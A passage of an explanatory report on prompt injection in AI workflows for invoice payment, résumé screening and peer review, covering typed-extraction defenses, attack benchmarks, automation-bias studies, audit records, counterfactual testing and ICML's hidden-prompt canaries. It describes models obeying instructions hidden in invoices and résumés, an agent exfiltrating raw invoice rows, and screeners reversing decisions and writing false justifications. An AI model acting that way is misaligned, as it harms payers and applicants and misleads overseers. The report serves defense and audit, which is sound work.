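$$\mathbf{AG}\,\big(\text{payment} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{payee tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big),$$

where **AG** means "at every point on every path" and "tainted" means derived from an untrusted source. If a path breaks the rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and tries again. This saves the company from discovering the problem halfway through a job, but the approximations involved can also block some safe plans.

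Dongol's proofs concern when an agent loses access to its tools. He compares the agent with a hypothetical copy that runs the same plan but never obeys a planted instruction, and counts as a leak only what the copy could not also have revealed. An agent passes if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, it has permanently lost every tool that an injection could call. Removing the tools after the agent has read an email is too late, even if it hasn't yet opened the secret file, because it may already hold other private data. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call. It covers only hijacking that leaks information, so it can't guarantee that a payment or a ranking is right. It also doesn't measure usefulness, since an agent would pass even if the software refused all its requests.

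### The $14,200 invoice, rebuilt

In the valve company's original workflow, a model judged whether the three documents matched. The company can rebuild the workflow so that the model only reads the documents.

1. A model without tools turns the invoice into four fields. The supplier has to be a name from the company's register, the amount a number within a set range, the date a valid date, and the bank account a string of digits of the right length. If anything doesn't fit, the invoice goes to a clerk.
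2. Code finds the supplier's open purchase order and the warehouse's own delivery record, and calculates what the company owes.
3. Code compares the bank account with the one in the register. If they differ, the payment stops until someone has called the supplier on the number already in the register, never one from the invoice or email.
4. If everything matches and the total is under $15,000, code pays and closes the order, so a second copy of the invoice will fail. Everything else goes to a clerk.
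5. Code writes the record from the fields and the results of each check, with no explanation from the model.

Let *p* be the agreed price, *m* the number of valves ordered, *n* the number delivered, *a* the amount on the invoice and *b* its bank account. The company owes *w* = *p* × min(*m*, *n*). If *b\** is the account in the register, the rule is

$$\text{pay } w \text{ to } b^{*} \quad \text{if } a = w < 15{,}000 \text{ and } b = b^{*}.$$

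The invoice's figures, *a* and *b*, appear only in the conditions. The company takes the amount and the account it uses from its own records, so the payment satisfies Nikolaou and colleagues' rule about tainted payees and amounts. A stricter system that also tracks conditions would reject this, because the invoice still helps decide whether the payment happens. The designer would then need an explicit exception, like Garby and colleagues' "endorse", where the match succeeds. The field checks in step 1 also follow Clark and Wilson's rule about outside data.

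Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction saying that this supplier no longer needs a purchase order. The instruction may fully mislead the model that reads the invoice, but the model has no field in which to report an exemption, and the code checks for the order anyway. If the instruction makes the model report $14,999 instead, the amounts don't match and the invoice goes to a clerk. If it makes the model name a different supplier, the worst likely result is that the other supplier is paid money it was already owed, into its usual account.

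The new process also catches the supplier who delivers 28 valves and bills for 40. A doctored delivery note worked in the old process because the model read the supplier's copy. The new process uses the warehouse's count, which gives 28 × $355 = $9,940. The invoice is for $14,200, so the company doesn't pay until a clerk has resolved the difference.

A forged request to change a supplier's bank details usually arrives as a polite email from someone posing as the supplier, with a new account number and often a new phone number. The new account doesn't match the register, and the call to confirm the change goes to the old number, where the real supplier knows nothing about it. Whoever confirms a real change should approve that exact account, since Dongol shows that an injected request can use up a more general approval.

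The rebuilt workflow sends honest invoices to clerks more often, because even a $12 delivery charge prevents a match. The company could accept invoices within 1% of the expected total and pay the amount billed, but a supplier who discovered this could add $142 to every invoice, or $1,704 over a year of monthly orders.

### What still gets through

The design works for valves because the company can count them. But if a consultant works 30 hours and bills for 38, the company may have no independent record to compare the bill with. The 38 is a valid number, and the model extracts it correctly. The doctored photo of the van passes in the same way, because it does show damage and the model correctly enters "yes" in the field for visible damage. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception.

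Someone in accounts will eventually ask for a free-text "notes" field, because invoices sometimes contain useful explanations. If another model reads the notes, the supplier can give it instructions again. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that even a reply drafted by a quarantined model can carry an injection to the recipient's own AI assistant. The company can show the notes only to people, or keep them sealed as in the repair for boundary laundering. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that releases a free-text answer to the agent only after the user has seen the question, the source and the answer, and approved it.

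A workflow with fixed rules can still fail if its source records are wrong. If a warehouse worker copies "40" from the supplier's packing slip without counting, the supplier has in effect written the company's delivery record. If a fraudster gets the phone number in the register changed in January and sends new bank details in March, the call to confirm those details goes to the fraudster. The code will apply the correct rule to the false information, and the log will show no error.

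Hiring is harder still, because no record exists of how good each applicant is. Typed extraction can help with the parts that resemble an invoice. A model can extract years of experience and qualifications, and code can apply the minimum requirements, so an applicant cannot relax them by claiming that the employer already has. Reading each résumé separately also keeps one applicant's text from affecting the others' assessments. But if the form has a field for overall merit from 0 to 10, a hidden sentence in a résumé can turn a 5 into a 9, which is also a valid value. The employer can remove the field and have code add up points for verifiable facts, but it would then lose the model's assessment of unusual careers, and applicants would soon learn which facts earn points.

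### Better models or better architecture?

The case for elaborate safeguards is less obvious with newer models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's model succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition against 13 slightly older models, in which 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that attacks succeeded against every one of those models at least some of the time. If progress continues at this rate, a company might reasonably question giving up half its agent's usefulness to stop attacks that rarely work.

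Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and the result may not be due entirely to the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on the earlier Opus 4.8 worked 31.5% of the time without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. With the safeguards on and step-by-step reasoning off, Opus 4.8 also had zero successful attacks across 129 environments. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, which did not adapt to the model.

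Willison (2026) takes a position between the two. Commenting on a case in which 6,000 injection attempts failed, he accepts that training makes these attacks much harder. He still advises against using a system in production if an attack on it could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Under that advice, the valve company could let a model sort the mail but would not let it choose the bank account.

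Architectural defenses have been less secure in practice than their proofs suggest. CaMeL had unintended holes, and three agents that were each secure alone became insecure when they worked together. A proof covers the system as its author described it, and a later change, such as adding a notes field, can make that description false. Still, these failures are easier to deal with than a model's. Researchers could trace them to a line of the plan or a message between agents and close that route for every attack that used it, which nobody can do for a model that follows one malicious instruction in a thousand.

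The two approaches also protect against different attacks. Fixed plans and typed fields keep an invoice from changing the payment rule, however persuasive it is. They can't detect a forged payment request in a file that the user has asked the agent to follow, but a model that reads the file carefully might. The architecture also reduces task completion less when the models are stronger. On a second benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL on each agent cut the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Closing the hole between agents lowered the rate for those two by less than one additional point.

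## Does human review catch manipulated decisions?

The rebuilt invoice workflow sends a clerk every case that code can't settle. Many employers also leave the final decision to a person, and *AI Prompt Injections*, a guide for employers from the law firm Mintz, calls meaningful human review "the single most important safeguard". But to catch a manipulated decision, a reviewer needs the original evidence, enough time to read it, the authority to overrule the model, and a reason to doubt the model, and a workflow can easily leave out any of these.

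### What the reviewer gets to see

Suppose a recruiter sees only the applicants a model put forward and reads only its summary of each one. If a hidden sentence in a résumé changed the model's rating, it may also have changed the summary she uses to check that rating. Roy and colleagues note that a screening system can influence which applications get attention, and how candidates are described, before a person reviews anything.

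Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the evidence available to a reviewer matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. An instruction planted in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

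Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Honest requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
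| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the evidence. The further gain from linking it could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe. At a real company, the share of unsafe requests would be far lower, and reviewers would probably be less alert.

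### Biased advice in a hiring experiment

Reviewers who have the evidence may still follow the model because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in *No Thoughts Just AI* by giving people biased recommendations about job applicants.

Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four candidates, two White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, had work histories that the researchers had matched for quality. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Because participants had to choose three, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. Each participant did this four times, first without AI advice and then with three kinds of simulated advice. The moderately biased advice copied the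 bias the researchers had measured in real models. The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 decisions across 16 occupations.

| AI advice | Well-paid jobs: advice favouring White candidates | Well-paid jobs: reviewers favouring White candidates | Low-paid jobs: advice favouring White candidates | Low-paid jobs: reviewers favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
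| Balanced | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderately for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Entirely for them | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Entirely against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the advice was moderately biased, people's choices didn't differ significantly from it. They resisted only the most extreme advice, and only slightly. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Some participants who called the advice poor or unimportant still followed it.

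The experiment concerned racial bias, but a hidden instruction that favours one applicant would also give a reviewer a slanted recommendation with no visible cause. The results may overstate how readily a reviewer would follow such a recommendation. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants could use the advice to break a tie without choosing a weaker candidate. The simulated AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the study can't show whether people would have accepted him if it had. But participants didn't always read carefully. The researchers discarded 345 of the original 2,300 decisions (15%) because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate without any recommendation.

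Four minutes is very little time to review five résumés, but more time may not be enough. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, reports that earlier studies have reached different conclusions about whether time pressure increases automation bias.

### Do professionals do better?

A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the three sound recommendations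 helped both groups equally, scores on the three cases with flawed recommendations were about 28 points lower on average.

Experience helps reviewers somewhat in resisting wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. An attacker could build trust in a similar way by sending several honest invoices before a false one.

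Some evidence suggests that human reviewers don't always defer to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The Parliament Magazine cites UK child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, doctors' notes showed no detectable sign that the doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. The trial didn't plant errors, so it can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

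Professionals also need to feel free to disagree with the model. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, and they followed biased advice as often as fair advice. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The European Commission, whose research centre ran the study, concludes that reviewers need guidance on when to override the AI.

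Even a reviewer with clear authority may not use it if disagreeing takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A review form has the same drawback if approval takes one click but rejection requires a written justification.

### Too many requests and too little suspicion

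*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people notice that an agent is working against them. The researchers gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised. One task was to choose the best candidate from a set of CVs, one of which contained a hidden instruction. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

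Of the people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 25% of those interrupted by an alert when the agent's output looked suspicious. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so this comparison is less certain than it looks. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards. One teacher, who used to think AI output needed double or triple checking, said "but this was just fine".

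Frequent requests for approval also wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure. A company that gives an agent more freedom because staff always approve its actions could therefore be wrong to assume that they trust it.

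One remedy is to ask people for approval less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic cut the number of approval prompts in its coding agent by 84% by automatically approving actions inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where they can do little damage. Software can also block some actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. For one agent, it cut the number of attacks that led to an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100.

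### Review designs that help

These failures don't mean that review is useless, because its design affects the results.

A recruiter who rates a résumé 4 before seeing the model's score of 9 has a reason to look again. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which over-reliance fell when people decided before seeing the AI's recommendation. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made their own identification before seeing the AI's, and they switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

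A medical trial that seems to contradict this tested how to benefit from good advice, while reviewers facing manipulation need to reject bad advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that doctors scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the doctors gave theirs first, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better. But this AI was usually right, scoring 87% alone.

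The trial also found that the AI's answers shifted towards the doctor's. In a sample of cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% when it had not. A company that wants two independent judgements should therefore keep the reviewer's notes out of the model's prompt.

A review screen could compare the page with the extracted text and highlight any words that the model received but the page doesn't show, much as the slower hireEZ detector did. Mintz notes that some applicant-tracking systems already expose hidden text by stripping the formatting. The evidence that this would help reviewers is indirect. In Li and colleagues' study, alerts that interrupted people raised the share who noticed an attack from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters, which are easy to check, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings, which take more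 work to check. Highlighting would make hidden text easy to check, as the cover letters were.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained serious errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, as an independent second review, a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

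The researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers, but a manipulated résumé would reach all the models, and the same trick might fool every one of them, as the laundered papers did. A second person is a better safeguard if they see the original document and not the first reviewer's verdict. If two people each independently catch 60% of manipulated cases, together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If both rely on the same misleading summary, the second person adds much less.

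**Review near the decision threshold.** Suppose applicants need a score of 7 and polishing an application adds at most half a point. Anyone who passes only because of polishing will score between 7 and 7.5, so reviewers can concentrate on that range. By checking scores just below 7, they may also find honest applicants whom cheats have displaced. But a hidden command that turns a 5 into a 9 puts an applicant above that range, so reviewers also need to check some of the highest scores.

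### Three out of a hundred

Suppose a company handles 10,000 cases a month and 1% of them, or 100, are manipulated. Reviewers check 5% at random and catch 60% of the manipulated cases they see. If *M* is the number of manipulated cases, *s* the share that reaches a reviewer and *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, the company catches

$$M \times s \times c = 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.6 = 3.$$

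Suppose reviewers see five of every 100 manipulated decisions and catch 60% of those they see. They catch three, and the other 97 get through. Training reviewers can't help much, because even perfect reviewers would catch only five. If software flags suspicious cases and sends half of the manipulated ones to review, the same reviewers catch 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 30.

The cost depends on how many of the 9,900 honest cases the software also flags. The table assumes ten minutes per review.

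| Cases sent to review | Honest cases | Manipulated cases | Caught | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 495 | 5 | 3 | 83 hours |
| Flagged, with 1% false alarms | 99 | 50 | 30 | 25 hours |
| Flagged, with 5% false alarms | 495 | 50 | 30 | 91 hours |
| Flagged, with 10% false alarms | 990 | 50 | 30 | 173 hours |

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the company catches ten times as many manipulated cases for about 9% more work. At 10%, the queue grows to 1,040 cases, twice what the reviewers can handle. If they still check only 500, picked at random, they catch about 14. If they rush through all 1,040, their 60% detection rate will probably fall.

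False alarms also harm honest people. With the best display, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rejected about 14% of honest requests. At that rate, reviewers checking 495 honest cases that had been flagged would wrongly reject about 70 of them, while catching 30 manipulated ones. Random review of 495 honest cases would wrongly reject just as many and catch only three manipulated ones, but it would spread the burden evenly. Flags may single out the same people every time, such as applicants who use a template with stray hidden text.

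Reviewers who check only flagged cases will never see the other 50 manipulated ones, and attackers who learn what triggers a flag will avoid triggering it. The company therefore still needs to check some cases at random, and it can also use those checks for audit.

### When a reviewer is a real safeguard

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions. Having a person approve every decision may be less safe than it sounds, because one full-time employee reviewing all 10,000 cases would have about a minute for each, and one in every hundred would be manipulated.

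The valve company's clerk handles exceptions. When an invoice for $14,200 arrives and the warehouse has counted only 28 valves, the clerk has a specific discrepancy to explain, can check records that the supplier didn't write, and can withhold payment. The clerk is a safeguard for the invoices that the code sends for review, but not for those it pays automatically.

A recruiter who has a minute to approve each of the model's summaries is much less able to catch manipulation. She can't see hidden text or the applicants the model rejected, and she has no particular reason to doubt any one case. Her approval may satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight, but if a manipulated application gets through, the record will show that she accepted it, and the company will have made her responsible for an error she had almost no chance of catching.

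## How can an organisation audit decisions made by AI?

A recruiter with a minute per application can't work out how the model reached its rating, but an auditor can spend a day on one case, months later, and run it again with parts removed. That requires evidence, and the valve company's original workflow stored only the decision and a sentence or two of reasons that the model wrote.

### What the record has to contain

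Suppose the valve company discovers in December that it overpaid a supplier in April. To find out why, an auditor has to reconstruct what the model received and trace what happened to its answer.

| Item in the record | What it can reveal about the April payment |
|---|---|
| Original file | What the supplier sent, including anything hidden |
| Text the model received | Words that the page didn't show |
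| Versions of the model, prompt and file converter | An update that changed the verdict on an identical invoice |
| Sources retrieved | The planted note from March about phone confirmations |
| Permissions at the time | Who could waive the delivery note |
| The model's output | Whether the model erred or a later step did |
| Results of policy checks | Whether code compared the amount and the account |
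| Human changes | Who overrode what, and what they had in front of them |

Much of this list also appears in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) by COSO, a joint body of five US associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives, best known for its internal control framework. COSO recommends keeping prompts, inputs, outputs, source references, model versions and settings, in proportion to what is at stake. One of its examples shows why the converter belongs on the list. A legal team used AI to find termination clauses in contracts, and the results got worse after a vendor updated the converter that turned scans into text. The team restored the old version within 24 hours. Without a record of the converter's version, the team might well have blamed the model.

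Roy and colleagues add that the record should keep evidence separate from exceptions. If an administrator waives the SQL requirement for an applicant, the record should show that the applicant lacks SQL and who waived the requirement. Marking the requirement as met would give the same result, but a later reader couldn't tell whether the applicant had the skill, someone had waived the requirement, or the model had made a mistake.

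The model shouldn't be able to edit any of the stored records. The files also need careful handling, because a hidden instruction still works when another model reads it. COSO suggests using AI to help monitor AI, which makes sense when there are thousands of cases to check. But a model that searches the logs for manipulation will be exposed to every manipulated document in them.

### Why the model's reasons are not proof

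An LLM generates the reasons for its rating one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing ensures that they match what produced the rating. For example, a model might give a résumé a 9 because of a hidden sentence, then cite the applicant's eight years of experience. Confirming that the applicant has that experience wouldn't show that it affected the rating.

Roy and colleagues cite earlier research that found such gaps between explanations and their causes. Their own audit tests whether the reasons agree with the résumé, the rules and the decision, which is a weaker property but one an outsider can observe.

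### An audit of four résumé screeners

The auditors started with 14 job descriptions from India, in IT, law, hospital management, medicine and education. For each job they generated a résumé with all the required qualifications, then made 14 variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. This gave them 210 résumés with known differences in qualifications. Fifteen people working in these fields checked the intended ranking and agreed with it in about 80% of 186 judgements, so the ranking itself was open to some dispute.

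Four open models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) assessed every résumé 20 times. Roy and colleagues compared six ways of asking for a judgement: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs for which the model's average judgement fell after three required qualifications were removed from the résumé.

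| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade, 1–5 | Score, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

When asked for a yes or no, Nemotron became less likely to shortlist the weakened candidate in only two of the 14 jobs, although its scores fell in all 14. An employer that records only yes or no would therefore miss most of the changes in the model's assessments. However, the same score means different things from different models. The cut-off that best reproduced a model's own shortlist was 53 for MiniMax and 73 for DeepSeek, so an employer that changed models and kept its old cut-off could change who gets an interview.

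With the checklist, all four models reliably noticed an added qualification. The checklist was less reliable when a required qualification was missing, which DeepSeek detected 87% of the time and MiniMax only 26%.

The second half of the audit tested who could change the rules. An internal user without that authority asked the model to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied about 65% of the time. Stating who may change the rule cut this to 6%, and marking the user's words as user text cut it to 1%. Typing an administrator's name into the request rarely worked, because the models relied on the identity the software supplied. Under the strictest setting, three of the four models still granted every request from a real administrator. This matters as much as the 1%, because a screener that refused everyone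 would also refuse unauthorised requests.

Instructions planted in the résumé were harder to stop. They included orders to give a particular result, claims that a manager had approved an exception, and instructions to loosen the standard of evidence. Without protection, compliance reached about 96%. Warning the model that the résumé was only evidence, and marking or separating its text, brought this below 6%. The effect varied between models, so an employer would have to test its own. GPT-OSS-120B followed none of the planted instructions once it had the warning, while Nemotron kept following them even with the warning and a marker between every word.

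Roy and colleagues then compared the reasons in 2,191 cases in which the model's ordinary decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

| Outcome of the attack | Cases | New faults in the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Decision reversed | 93 | 93 (100%) |
| Decision unchanged | 2,098 | 8 (0.4%) |

The 100% is less surprising given that the candidate's qualifications hadn't changed, so a model that reverses a correct decision has to either misreport them or contradict them. These two faults call for different checks. Ordinary code can catch a contradiction, such as shortlisting someone while listing a mandatory qualification as missing. In one of the published examples, though, the model changed both its decision and its finding, from "not met" to "met", and wrote a matching explanation. Because that output is consistent, only someone who reads the résumé will see that it is false.

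The audit used synthetic résumés and fixed attacks, whereas a real applicant could adapt to the screener. Roy and colleagues didn't test whether better records help recruiters catch mistakes. They also stress that their results apply to the whole configuration they tested, so changing the model, the prompt or the answer format means testing again.

### Running the case again

A counterfactual test reruns a case with one element changed to see whether that element drove the decision. It puts into practice the Judgment Integrity equation, which states that adding irrelevant content to a document should not change the decision.

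Suppose an auditor finds white text in a successful résumé. She deletes it, keeps everything else, including the model version and any retrieved notes, and runs the screener again. One run of each version isn't enough. Roy and colleagues repeated every assessment 20 times because answers can vary even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. If the model shortlists the original in 19 of 20 runs and the cleaned version in 4 of 20, the hidden text clearly matters. With one run of each, the auditor would have seen the same outcome twice with probability

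$$0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.23,$$

so nearly a quarter of such single comparisons would have missed the effect.

Deleting text can also change a result for reasons unrelated to what the text says, such as making the document shorter. To check for this, the auditor can remove a harmless passage of the same length and compare the results. If a résumé contains two hidden passages and either is enough to sway the decision, removing only one won't change the result, so the auditor also has to test removing both together.

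An auditor can reorder candidates to test whether their position affects the decision, which can happen even when nobody has planted text in a résumé. In the audit, all four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and DeepSeek and Nemotron chose it less than half the time when it came first. An applicant who can influence the order, for example by applying at the last minute, might therefore gain an advantage without adding anything to their résumé. With two candidates, an auditor can run both orders. Roy and colleagues ran all 24 orders of four candidates, but ten candidates have more than 3.6 million, so an auditor would have to sample them.

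Changing one fact tests whether the model uses the evidence it should. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé cut MiniMax's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted every version in every run. DeepSeek's estimated score for the same job rose by about two points when evidence of automated testing, a required skill, was removed. These results show that, even without an attack, neither model was fully applying the employer's rule. An auditor who didn't know this might mistake a model's ordinary insensitivity to evidence for manipulation.

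The same method can find unequal treatment. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of Indian caste surnames, but GPT-OSS-120B scored the same résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The study tested many names and jobs, so some large gaps may be due to chance, and an auditor would need to repeat this comparison before drawing a conclusion.

A counterfactual test shows which inputs a decision depended on, but not whether it should have depended on them. If the auditor removes the doctored photo from the van claim, the model will probably reject the claim, but it should also reject an honest claim without a photo. The auditor therefore still needs outside evidence to establish that the photo was forged.

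### Canaries

A canary is a planted marker or test case that reveals whether someone has used or steered a system improperly. The valve company could submit an invoice from an invented supplier for 40 valves when its delivery record shows 28, and block the payment at the last step. Since it knows the right answer, it can check whether its workflow and clerks find the discrepancy.

A few planted cases give only a rough measure of how often clerks catch manipulated invoices. If they catch 12 of 20, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The cases also need to resemble real attacks, because clerks who learn that planted invoices always come from unfamiliar suppliers will do well on the test without getting better at catching real manipulation.

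An organisation can also hide a marker in a document and later look for its trace in someone's output. The largest published example comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which used prompt injection to find out which of its reviewers had secretly relied on an LLM.

ICML had two policies on using LLMs in peer review. Policy A banned them, and Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers only if they were willing to follow it when reviewing others'. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' own account, reports that no reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A, so every reviewer the conference caught breaking Policy A had agreed to the ban.

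The method came from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), by Shah and three colleagues. The organisers compiled 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the PDF for any LLM to include both in its review. In trials shortly before the deadline, most models complied more than 80% of the time.

The random draw is what protects honest reviewers. Suppose someone writes a review unaided and happens to use ten of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that both of the paper's phrases are among those ten is

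$$\frac{10}{170{,}000} \times \frac{9}{169{,}999} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-9},$$

or about one in 320 million. This doesn't depend on any theory of how people write, which is where ordinary AI-text detectors go wrong. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001. A person also read each flagged review, in case the reviewer had found the hidden text and was merely reporting it.

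The markers exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted them. It removed 51 reviewers from the pool altogether because more than half of their reviews contained the markers. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. Those papers belonged to 398 of the 506, who were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. The other 108 had no such papers to lose. (The first version of the organisers' account wrongly linked all 506 to the rejected papers.)

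The 1% is a minimum. If the method missed reviews only when a model ignored the instruction, and models followed it 80% of the time, there would be about 1,000 such reviews instead of 795. But the method was public for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer could defeat it by removing the instruction or rewriting the answer. Agarwal and colleagues accept that it may catch only the most careless reviewers, who give a model the PDF and paste its output into the review.

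NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, used hidden prompts later that year. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes the complaints that followed. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, argued that a trap that assumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that he had hardly ever seen such strong support for anything in peer review, because people were tired of pasted AI reviews. They may be hearing from different people. ICML's use of hidden prompts is easier to defend because its reviewers had chosen between two policies.

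A more practical problem is that a reviewer can mistake the hidden prompt for cheating by the authors, as Auer did. He converts PDFs to Word files, which made the prompt visible. He initially rejected the paper because he assumed that its authors had planted the prompt to win a good review, and he reversed this only after he found similar text in a second paper. NeurIPS told reviewers who asked not to penalise authors, but a reviewer who never asked could have caused an honest paper to be rejected. The 0.0001 figure covers false accusations against reviewers, not against authors.

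Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. If the phrases were also the same, NeurIPS lost much of the protection against false matches that ICML got by drawing phrases at random, because a person who naturally writes those phrases would match on every paper. The organisers declined to discuss the details because doing so would make the prompts less effective.

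ICML also punished co-authors who had done nothing wrong, because everyone on a paper lost their place when one of them had broken the reviewing rules. Every paper carried a marker, so reviewers who legitimately used an LLM under Policy B may also have ended up with planted phrases in their reviews.

An insurer could use the same method on outside assessors who have promised to read claims themselves. It would do better to mention in their contracts that it may do this, and to tell them whom to ask about strange text in a file. A marker that turns up in a report is strong evidence that the assessor broke the promise, but the insurer learns very little if none appears.

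### How many cases to check

Suppose a share *r* of an organisation's decisions result from manipulation and an auditor picks *n* of them at random. The chance that the sample contains none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs

$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}.$$

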